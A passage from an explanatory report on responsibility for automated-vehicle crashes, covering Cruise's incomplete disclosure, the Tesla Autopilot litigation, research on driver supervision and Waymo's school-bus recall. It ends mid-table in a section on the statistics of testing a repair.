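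Abraham and colleagues also used each set of records to classify every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Someone relying on press coverage could therefore easily have misjudged whether the problem was growing.

Some of the mismatch arises because the database also includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. The paper also gives the overlap between the two sources as 85 months, although its dates span only 74. Neither problem is likely to account for such a large difference in the number of crashes, so the comparison strongly supports compulsory reporting as a way of counting them. It does not test whether companies describe the crashes honestly.

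### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driver fled. The taxi braked but hit her as well, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

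Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions. In this case the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was no longer tracking the woman's position accurately. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) note in *CEDAR-42001* that the remote assistants could not intervene before the manoeuvre was over.

Cruise employees had the full video by the next morning. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging when the company spoke that day to the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Cruise's representatives tried to play the full video in these meetings, but they did not mention that the car had moved again. They expected officials to see this in the video, but in at least three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept them from seeing all of it clearly.

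The DMV later said the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Cruise gave reporters a clip that left out the dragging, and kept sharing an incomplete account after its staff knew about the dragging. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, heard about the crash by telephone but did not receive the full video until more than two weeks later. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also omitted the dragging.

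The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company dismissed nine other senior staff in December.

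Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong with its disclosures. The firm interviewed 88 people, examined more than 200,000 documents and reported in January 2024. It described poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive regulators. According to the firm, the leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that the taxi, not the human driver, had caused the accident. The human driver was at fault for the first impact, but focusing on that led Cruise to neglect the part of the crash for which its own car was responsible.

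The finding about intent deserves some caution because Cruise chose and paid the firm. In November 2024 the company admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports and required extra reporting. The Utilities Commission added a $112,500 penalty.

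These penalties came to about $2.1 million, less than the woman's settlement, which the press reported as between $8 million and $12 million. They were also trivial for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt much more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The case suggests that the power to take cars off the road deters companies more than fines of this size. But that power can also tempt a company to hide a bad crash, unless regulators make clear that they will punish concealment more severely than they would have punished the crash itself.

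The duty to report gave prosecutors a specific false document to rely on, but it did not produce a full account. Cruise had the full video before it filed its first report, so lack of time does not explain the omission. A requirement to submit the video with the report would probably have helped more than a shorter deadline, because officials could then have watched the taxi drag the pedestrian without depending on what Cruise's staff chose to mention or on the quality of a video call.

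Protecting individuals might also have helped, since any of more than 100 employees could have told NHTSA what happened. A 2015 federal law lets the agency reward employees who report serious safety violations with 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, if the penalties exceed $1 million. For a $1.5 million penalty, the reward could be $150,000 to $450,000. This approach protects and pays the employee who reports while still punishing the company, so it doesn't fit entirely within either the no-blame or the liability view.

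### Tesla's early account of a fatal crash

Publishing information early can also mislead people. In March 2018, a Tesla Model X using the company's Autopilot driver assistance hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla was a party to the NTSB's investigation, but within a week of the crash it published its own account without the Board's approval. Tesla said that Huang had received several warnings earlier in the drive to hold the wheel, and that the car had not detected his hands on it for the six seconds before impact.

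The Board removed Tesla from the investigation in April, objecting that releasing incomplete information encourages speculation about the cause. Tesla said it had withdrawn, and accused the Board of caring more about headlines than safety. In June the Board published a preliminary report that added context to the facts Tesla had released. The warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, and the car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds. It had also steered left towards the barrier and sped up in the final seconds.

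The Board's final report attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to Huang's inattention, probably caused by a phone game. Tesla had been right that the driver's behaviour mattered, but the facts it selected drew attention away from the car's steering. Expelling a company is an awkward sanction for this, because the Board can still compel it to hand over data but loses the willing help of its engineers. The Board eventually published the missing facts in this case, and doing so promptly might discourage selective accounts better than expulsion.

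### Sharing crash data between companies

If one company's taxi brakes late for a man carrying a mattress, other companies' cars may have the same weakness. Unless the first company tells them, each may discover the problem by injuring somebody. This is why NHTSA's first federal policy on automated vehicles, published in 2016, encouraged companies to share crash and near-miss data with one another after removing personal information. American airlines already pool safety data through a programme run by the research organisation MITRE, without revealing to one another which airline had which problem.

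Self-driving companies have a commercial reason not to share safety data, because they compete on driving skill. Airlines compete mainly on fares and routes, so they lose little by warning a rival about a dangerous approach. A robotaxi company may have driven millions of miles to encounter a rare situation, and a competitor could use its data to improve a rival product for free. Suppose one company drives 20 million miles a month, another drives 2 million, and each finds one instructive event per million miles. If they share everything, the larger company contributes 20 events a month and receives 2. It might then look less hard for such events, which would make everyone less safe. Its lawyers would also worry that injured people could demand the shared files.

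The objection is strong for raw sensor data but weaker for a short description of what happened. "An adult carrying a mattress that hides the head and shoulders crosses at dusk" is enough for another company to build a simulation, and it reveals nothing about how the first company's network works. A rival with different cameras might get little from the raw data anyway. The description does reveal that the first company's car failed, but that is a poor reason for secrecy after an injury on a public road. NHTSA's published reports already share such descriptions with almost no extra work when the narrative is left readable, and redacting it prevents other companies from learning from the crash.

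### Matching the rule to the information

The evidence does not favour the same approach to disclosure for every kind of information about Tomas's crash. The case for compulsory disclosure is clearest for what the car recorded, including its speed, the video and the software version. The company has these records whether or not anyone wants to talk, and the California comparison suggests that the press would miss most such crashes. The regulator should get the files themselves, since Cruise's reports show how much a written summary can omit.

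Protection is better suited to events that leave no obvious trace. Suppose that, a month before the taxi hit Tomas, a remote assistant had noticed it braking late for a woman carrying a ladder. No vehicle touched her, so the Standing General Order would not require a report, and NHTSA would not know to ask about it. A confidential scheme like the one NASA runs would give the assistant a safe way to report the event. There is good evidence from aviation that people use such schemes, and that they stop reporting when they lose confidence in the scheme. It is less certain that one would work as well in an industry with so few companies.

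Under either arrangement, investigators should use their own replays to check the company's explanation of why the taxi braked late. Cruise and Tesla both gave accounts that were accurate in parts but misleading as a whole. A penalty for false statements does little to stop a company from misleading investigators with selected true ones, and immunity would not remove its commercial reasons for doing so.

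What the manager knew about the three failed simulations is the hardest information to obtain, because the manager has a lot to lose by revealing it. Offering the manager immunity could mean giving up the chance to punish recklessness. Investigators or a court can demand the test results and messages, much as the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* obtained the missing crash data. Protecting the manager's colleagues may be more useful than protecting the manager, because the colleagues can tell investigators which documents to demand.

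These arrangements can work together if the law protects what a person reports but not the records behind it. The remote assistant's name and account could stay confidential, and NHTSA could still demand the video of the woman with the ladder. Otherwise, a company could ask an employee to file a confidential report about every embarrassing event and then claim that the video was confidential too.

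## How much of the blame a user can fairly carry

Once investigators have a car's data, the user's mistake is often the easiest to find, such as an ignored takeover request or a long stretch with no hands on the wheel. Blaming the user is fair only if they could reasonably have done better. Psychologists have tested this for both jobs that companies leave to users: supervising driver assistance and taking over from a Level 3 system.

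### Supervising a car that seldom fails

Supervision is hardest when a system fails silently, making a dangerous mistake without alerting the driver. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on such failures. Drivers who were busy with another task when the lane-keeping failed reacted more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often. In another experiment, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually. The comparison with manual driving matters for blame because the legal standard is usually what an ordinary careful driver would have done, and that driver has been driving the car rather than supervising a system.

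Watching the road is not always enough to prevent a crash. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a bag of rubbish in its path. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They concluded that these drivers saw the danger but did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

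Some experiments may make supervision look easier than it is. In every automated trial in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car heads for a side collision with a motorcycle and gives no alert. The researchers tell participants beforehand that the system may cause collisions. An owner whose car has driven them to work for six months without trouble has much less reason to expect a failure.

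Reminders also have a weakness, since drivers can learn to respond to them without watching the road any more closely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, lent a Tesla to 14 people for a month each. The drivers triggered 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, and typically responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Other design changes look more promising. *From Awareness to Intent* cites evidence that projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen helps drivers respond to silent failures, presumably because they can see the mistake before the car makes it.

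A driver who watches a film is still to blame, but these results mean that some attentive drivers will fail too, and that a company can predict this when it decides to rely on them.

### Taking over in time

How quickly people take over depends so much on the situation that a single figure can mislead. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* describes an analysis of 520 cases in which average times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres. Four manufacturers reported shorter times in 1,143 other cases, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. If their drivers were trained testers, as seems likely, ordinary owners would probably be slower.

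Takeover time is usually measured up to the driver's first action, which may come before the driver understands what is happening. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study, drivers had eight seconds to respond to a request to take over, and could regain control by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button. Someone who has been reading can press a pedal quickly without knowing whether the next lane is clear.

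Some cars give drivers far less time than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that their steering systems could not handle. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it drifted out of its lane, and the other an average of 0.47 seconds before. That is roughly a fifth of the average takeover time, so a driver who waited for the request had almost no chance of taking over before the car left its lane.

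A company that sells driver assistance can argue that the rules required the driver to watch the lane, not wait for a request to take over. This argument is weaker if the company knew that many drivers would come to rely on those requests. A company that sells a Level 3 system cannot make the argument at all, because it has told users that they may stop watching.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in a complex automated system can protect the technology in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the moral and legal blame, despite having only limited control over what the system did. A company may arrange this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident.

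One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators shut off backup pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters and had cut corners on testing valves.

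Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to examining those actions in isolation from the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. This is close to James Reason's point about latent conditions, but Elish also explains who benefits. If the public believes that the equipment worked and a person failed, the company can keep using the equipment.

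Some users have plenty of control and use it recklessly, such as an owner who chooses to hang a weight on the steering wheel. Elish's concept is about blame that exceeds a person's control, so it does not reduce this owner's blame. It also cannot settle how much blame is too much, so someone still has to find out what the user knew and could do. The concept is most useful as a reason to keep investigating after finding a careless user, because others may also have failed seriously.

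### How people divide blame between driver and car

Elish relied on a few accidents and their press coverage. Awad, Levine and colleagues tested the idea experimentally in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018). Participants read short scenarios in which a car killed a pedestrian, then rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. In most scenarios, one driver controlled the car while another monitored and could override the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

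When only one driver made a mistake, for example by overriding a correct decision and swerving into a pedestrian, participants blamed that driver. Whether the driver was human or a machine made no significant difference.

The result changed when both drivers made a mistake. In these stories the car was heading for the pedestrian and neither driver swerved. With the machine driving and a human monitoring, as with Tesla's Autopilot, the car and its maker received about 60 out of 100 for blame, and the human received about 70. A fully autonomous car that made the same mistake with no human involved received about 76. So the car and its maker received about 16 points less blame for the same mistake when a human had also failed to intervene.

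Awad and colleagues found this pattern in two studies, with 786 and 382 participants. They did not find it in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Participants considered the human and the machine equally competent, so low expectations of machines do not explain the difference.

In four later experiments with 1,045 people, Peng Liu and Yong Du compared equally severe crashes of partly automated cars with different causes. Participants judged the crash more harshly when the automation had caused it, and they blamed the automation and its creators more than they blamed a human who had caused an equivalent crash. This conflicts with Awad and colleagues' finding about single mistakes, but not with their finding about shared ones. The finding about shared mistakes is more relevant to driver assistance, because a system's error usually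 leads to a crash only if the driver also fails to correct it.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient on makers of these cars, and suggest that national safety rules may work better than lawsuits. The worry is reasonable, but their participants read a few sentences and had no evidence about warnings or alternative designs, while a jury may hear weeks of such evidence.

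### The safety driver in Tempe

Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death, but in 2020 they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The safety driver deserves some of the blame because of her own conduct. She was streaming a television show when her whole job was to watch the road, and she knew that Uber banned phones. She was also responsible for testing software still in development, unlike an owner who supervises a car on the way to work.

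However, Uber had much more influence than she did over how hard her job was. If she had been watching the road but reacted too late, as some of Victor's drivers did, Uber's decisions about staffing, supervision and braking could still have led to the same death.

Her sentence was fairly light, and it is reasonable to think she deserved it. The outcome resembles a moral crumple zone because she was the only one convicted of a crime. Prosecutors may have been right that they could not prove a crime by Uber. If so, the criminal case was bound to give a poor picture of how responsibility was divided, because it could deal with only one of the parties.

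### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

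The evidence against McGee was strong. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he accepted that reacting to a stop sign was his job, not the car's, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, which interrupted his use of Autopilot. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. He had received one strikeout on this trip, and one more chime would have triggered another.

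Some of this evidence also counts against Tesla. The company had recorded McGee's misuse but did not significantly restrict his access to Autopilot. The manual stated that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on a two-lane rural road with hardly any lighting. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and get better at detecting inattentive drivers, but Tesla did not respond.

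Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Beth Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which was not so obvious. McGee had described Autopilot as a "copilot" and believed it would stop for a parked car. So he could have known he was in charge and still been badly wrong about what would happen if he looked down.

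The plaintiffs' case also had weaknesses. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. One expert believed the name "Autopilot" had misled McGee, but had no study showing that it confused drivers. The court cited a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. That is a small share, but still a lot of people when there are many owners.

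#### The missing crash data

The car had saved a "collision snapshot", a file recording what its cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the file to Tesla's servers right after the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted the server copy too. When a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre about two months after the crash, a technician told him the data was corrupted.

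For years, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the file. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker, who found the data within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. Bloom did not find enough evidence that the failure was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

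The hacker's annotated video, made from the file, showed the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The car's planned path went straight through the parked Tahoe. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned McGee, while Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had plenty of time if he had been looking.

Both could be right. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, so an alert at that moment would have given McGee less time than drivers take on average to regain control. Automatic braking might have made the collision less severe. But the better argument against Tesla is that it could have made McGee's habit much harder to continue during the three months before the crash.

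#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay $43 million (Michigan Public, 2025). It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, so Tesla's total was $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

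Tesla said a pretrial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs said the limit was a multiple of the full $129 million in compensation, so the award could stand. In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

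Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed jointly with other business groups, supports Tesla. It lists three features the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a restriction on where Autopilot worked, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber argues that none of these was industry custom in 2019, and that braking for objects beside the road could have caused rear-end collisions. It fears that companies will leave out useful safety technology if adding some exposes them to liability for not adding more.

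The point about braking is sound because false alarms do harm, but the argument about the other two features is less convincing. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, a driver assistance system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver. One competitor's product does not establish an industry custom, but it shows that the features were practical.

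Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But whether a company deserves punishment is a separate question from its share of the fault. It could bear a third of the fault and still have behaved badly enough to be punished, or bear all of it because of an honest mistake. It is fairer to ask whether $200 million in punitive damages is excessive. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

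If the verdict stands, it will be a counterexample to the prediction that juries don't hold manufacturers liable when the driver was careless. But this jury also heard about the missing data, which Tesla considered a distraction from the real issues. The percentages of fault may therefore partly reflect how Tesla behaved after the crash, even though comparative fault should depend only on what caused it.

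### A floored accelerator in Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, failed to turn where a residential street ended, drove into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls the driver assistance system that was on Autopilot, but NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) identifies it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is more capable. The NTSB found that the driver had switched the system on and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph at impact, on a street with a 30 mph limit.

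The driver told police that he passed out while the system was driving, and his phone contained a search for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. He faces a manslaughter charge, Notebookcheck reports. The woman's family has sued Tesla, claiming among other things that the technology failed to detect the end of the road and stop (Transport Topics, 2026).

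This looks like the clearest of the three cases for blaming the user, because the data contradict the idea that the system chose this speed. Without the data, the driver's first account might have led people to blame the software. The Board has not found the driver responsible, although some reports state that it has. Its findings are preliminary, and it is still determining the probable cause.

A fully pressed accelerator shows what the driver's foot did, but not why. He might have wanted to go faster, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal. A driver who passed out without warning could not have acted otherwise and would not be to blame, but one who knew he was likely to pass out should not have been driving. Phone searches for a more aggressive system are weak evidence of what he meant to do at that moment.

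In Key Largo, Autopilot kept steering while McGee pressed the accelerator. The Board has not yet explained what, if anything, Full Self-Driving continued to do during the override in Katy. Drivers sometimes have good reason to override the system, but few emergencies call for driving at 70 mph towards a house at the end of a street, so it is reasonable to ask Tesla whether the car could have detected this and cut the power.

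### When a share of the blame is fair

The three cases suggest five things to check before blaming a user.

| Condition | Safety driver in Tempe | George McGee in Key Largo | Driver in Katy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knew that she had to watch the road | Knew that he was in charge, but expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle | Not yet clear |
| Warning | Alert 0.2 seconds before impact | Many warnings about inattention, but no audible alert about the junction | Not yet clear |
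| Time | Two to four seconds for an attentive driver | About 11 seconds from 1,000 feet away at 62 mph | Not yet clear |
| Ability to act | Could brake, but after many uneventful trips | Could brake | Depends on whether he was conscious |
| Design | One person per car and little supervision | Autopilot worked on an unsuitable road and was easy to restart after a strikeout | The car reached 70 mph on a 30 mph street |

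Ability to act comes first, because a user who could not have acted differently at any stage should carry no blame. A driver who looks up half a second before impact cannot prevent the crash, but could have looked up earlier. The time available to act should therefore be counted from when a careful user would have noticed the problem. The standard should assume that this careful user has supervised a reliable machine for weeks and reacts more slowly as a result. Otherwise, it would be a standard that many attentive people in Victor's experiment failed to meet.

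A user may know the rule, which is to keep watching, without knowing what the car will do if they break it. Companies tend to treat these two kinds of knowledge as one. McGee knew the rule, so he was careless to break it. But someone who looks down knowing that the car will not stop for a parked vehicle is taking a much more serious risk than someone who wrongly believes that it will. If the company's advertising encouraged that wrong belief, the company should answer for it.

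A warning helps show what a driver knew only if it was specific and left time to respond. McGee's strikeouts are good evidence that he knew he was using Autopilot carelessly. They are equally good evidence that Tesla knew, and after the first few, Tesla had more reason to doubt that another chime would change his behaviour. If a company can see that its warnings are failing and has a better option, such as a longer lockout, each ignored warning increases its responsibility.

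A driver who misuses a system is just as careless when its design invites the misuse, but the company then bears responsibility of its own. Percentages of fault can mislead here because a court is dividing damages and has to make the shares add up to 100%, so a worse driver automatically means a smaller share for the company. Moral blame does not have to add up to a fixed total. If McGee had been drunk as well as distracted, a jury might have given him 80% of the fault, but Tesla's decision to let Autopilot run on that road would have been no better or worse.

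## Whether the repairs made after an accident work

After a crash, the next pedestrian is safer only if someone repairs the car and the repair works, however a court divides the blame. Supporters of open investigation depend most on repairs working, because a better system is most of what they offer in place of payment or punishment. In the best-documented test so far, Waymo tried to stop its taxis from driving past school buses, but incidents continued after the company had updated every affected car.

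### From a finding to a repair

Suppose investigators have found why the taxi braked late for Tomas and his mattress, and engineers have retrained its network. In replays of the crash, the new version brakes in time.

The engineers also have to rerun old tests to make sure that the change hasn't broken something that used to work, which is called regression testing. A network that has learned to brake for mattresses might start braking for billboards, so they run it through thousands of situations that don't involve mattresses and compare its driving with the old version's.

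If the results are good, the company releases the software to a small part of the fleet, watches those cars for a few days and then updates the rest. It keeps checking for late braking afterwards. If a taxi brakes late for somebody carrying a wardrobe, the company has to reopen the case, because either the repair was too narrow or the diagnosis was wrong. A regulator can also reopen it, as NHTSA does through a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the defect.

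Robotaxis are much easier to fix than ordinary cars because a company that owns its fleet can update every car within days, while owners of ordinary cars often ignore recall notices. An update can also spread a new fault just as quickly, which is how the school bus problem began.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from the side. When a bus stops on a two-lane road without a median, every state requires traffic in both directions to stop, because children may be about to cross.

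On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from the press and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

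By late November, Austin's school district had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its buses 19 times, using cameras it had put on all 519 buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo traced the fault to software it had released on 20 August and installed widely in mid-September. The company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September, the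 day of the Atlanta incident.

Keeping out of the way of buses had caused no known problem of this kind until someone changed a different part of the system. Regression testing is meant to catch such faults, so either Waymo had no test that covered this one or the test missed it.

Waymo made the repair fairly quickly. In October it noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, and its engineers found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. After testing it, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 driving systems, reporting 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

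The cars had already been running the new software for more than three weeks by the time of the recall, so the recall changed nothing in them. Someone who read about a recall in December could easily have thought a second repair was coming.

### Disagreement in Austin

On 5 November, Waymo told the Austin school district that software updates were in place to solve the problem. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had followed, and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, because the release only began on 5 November. Waymo could have avoided that confusion by telling the district when the release would finish.

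In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA's defects office whether it would stop driving at those times, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but not to stop driving at those times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient. Waymo told Shepardson (2025) that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (*Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

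In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district's total had reached 24.

The district recorded 19 violations in about 13 weeks of term up to 20 November, or roughly three every two weeks. It recorded another five by mid-January, in about five weeks of term excluding the holidays, or about one a week. With so few incidents, this could be a modest improvement or none at all. Either way, a repair that had removed the cause should have left fewer violations than this.

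### A wrong answer from Michigan

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car then prompted a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. While it waited, another car went past in the lane to its right. The assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account and counts six vehicles that passed the bus. None of them hit anyone.

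This car moved off because a person gave it the wrong answer. The November update could not have prevented that, since it was meant for cases where a car moves off because it has calculated that it is in the way. At least one violation after the repair therefore had a different cause from the one in the recall, which suggests that the diagnosis was incomplete rather than mistaken.

The assistant may not deserve the blame. The Board has not reported what the assistant could see, how long they had to answer or how many other cars were waiting. It also hasn't explained why the car needed to ask about a bus with its lights flashing and its arms extended. Waymo could give assistants a better view, have a second person confirm any answer that allows a car to pass a bus, or make the car stay put whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm. The last repair would protect children whether an assistant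 was tired or badly trained.

The Board is also investigating a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. It later added a 25 March incident to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The Board has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

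### The regulator reopens the case

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, about three-quarters of the company's own fleet according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will now assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. If the repair fell short, the agency could demand a new or wider recall.

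The repair could have reduced the rate of incidents even though most came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The fault was on the road for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair. Nearly a year then passed before the recall query, including perhaps 35 weeks of school. Suppose there were 15 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair and 25 in the 35 school weeks after it. The rate would have fallen from 1.7 a week to 0.7. If the fleet also met more buses each week as it grew, the rate per bus would have fallen further.

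Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA's notice treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This secrecy is hard to justify, because publishing a count of illegal passes would reveal nothing about how the software works, and parents in Austin have an obvious interest in knowing the number.

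Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Citations are a poor measure of a repair, because each one requires a camera or a witness and then a police officer who acts on the evidence. The schools were also closed for much of the summer. But Austin has cameras on every bus, and there were still about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and the recall query. At the winter's rate of one violation a week, there would have been about 20 violations. If the cameras recorded none, Waymo's cars have improved a great deal, and changes made after November 2025 probably contributed, because the original update had not been enough.

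### How many buses a car has to stop for

A company can test a repair much better than this by counting encounters as well as failures. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars encountered thousands of school buses a week. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a fleet illegally passes 20 of the 40,000 stopped school buses it meets before a repair, a rate of 1 in 2,000, and none of the 2,000 it meets afterward. This doesn't show that the repair worked, because at the old rate the company would have expected only one failure in 2,000 encounters, and it could have avoided that one by luck.

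If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* encounters without a failure by luck is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this is close to e^(−*np*), where e is about 2.718. A common convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The chance is 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* encounters with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

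| Encounters without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of this run if the repair did nothing |
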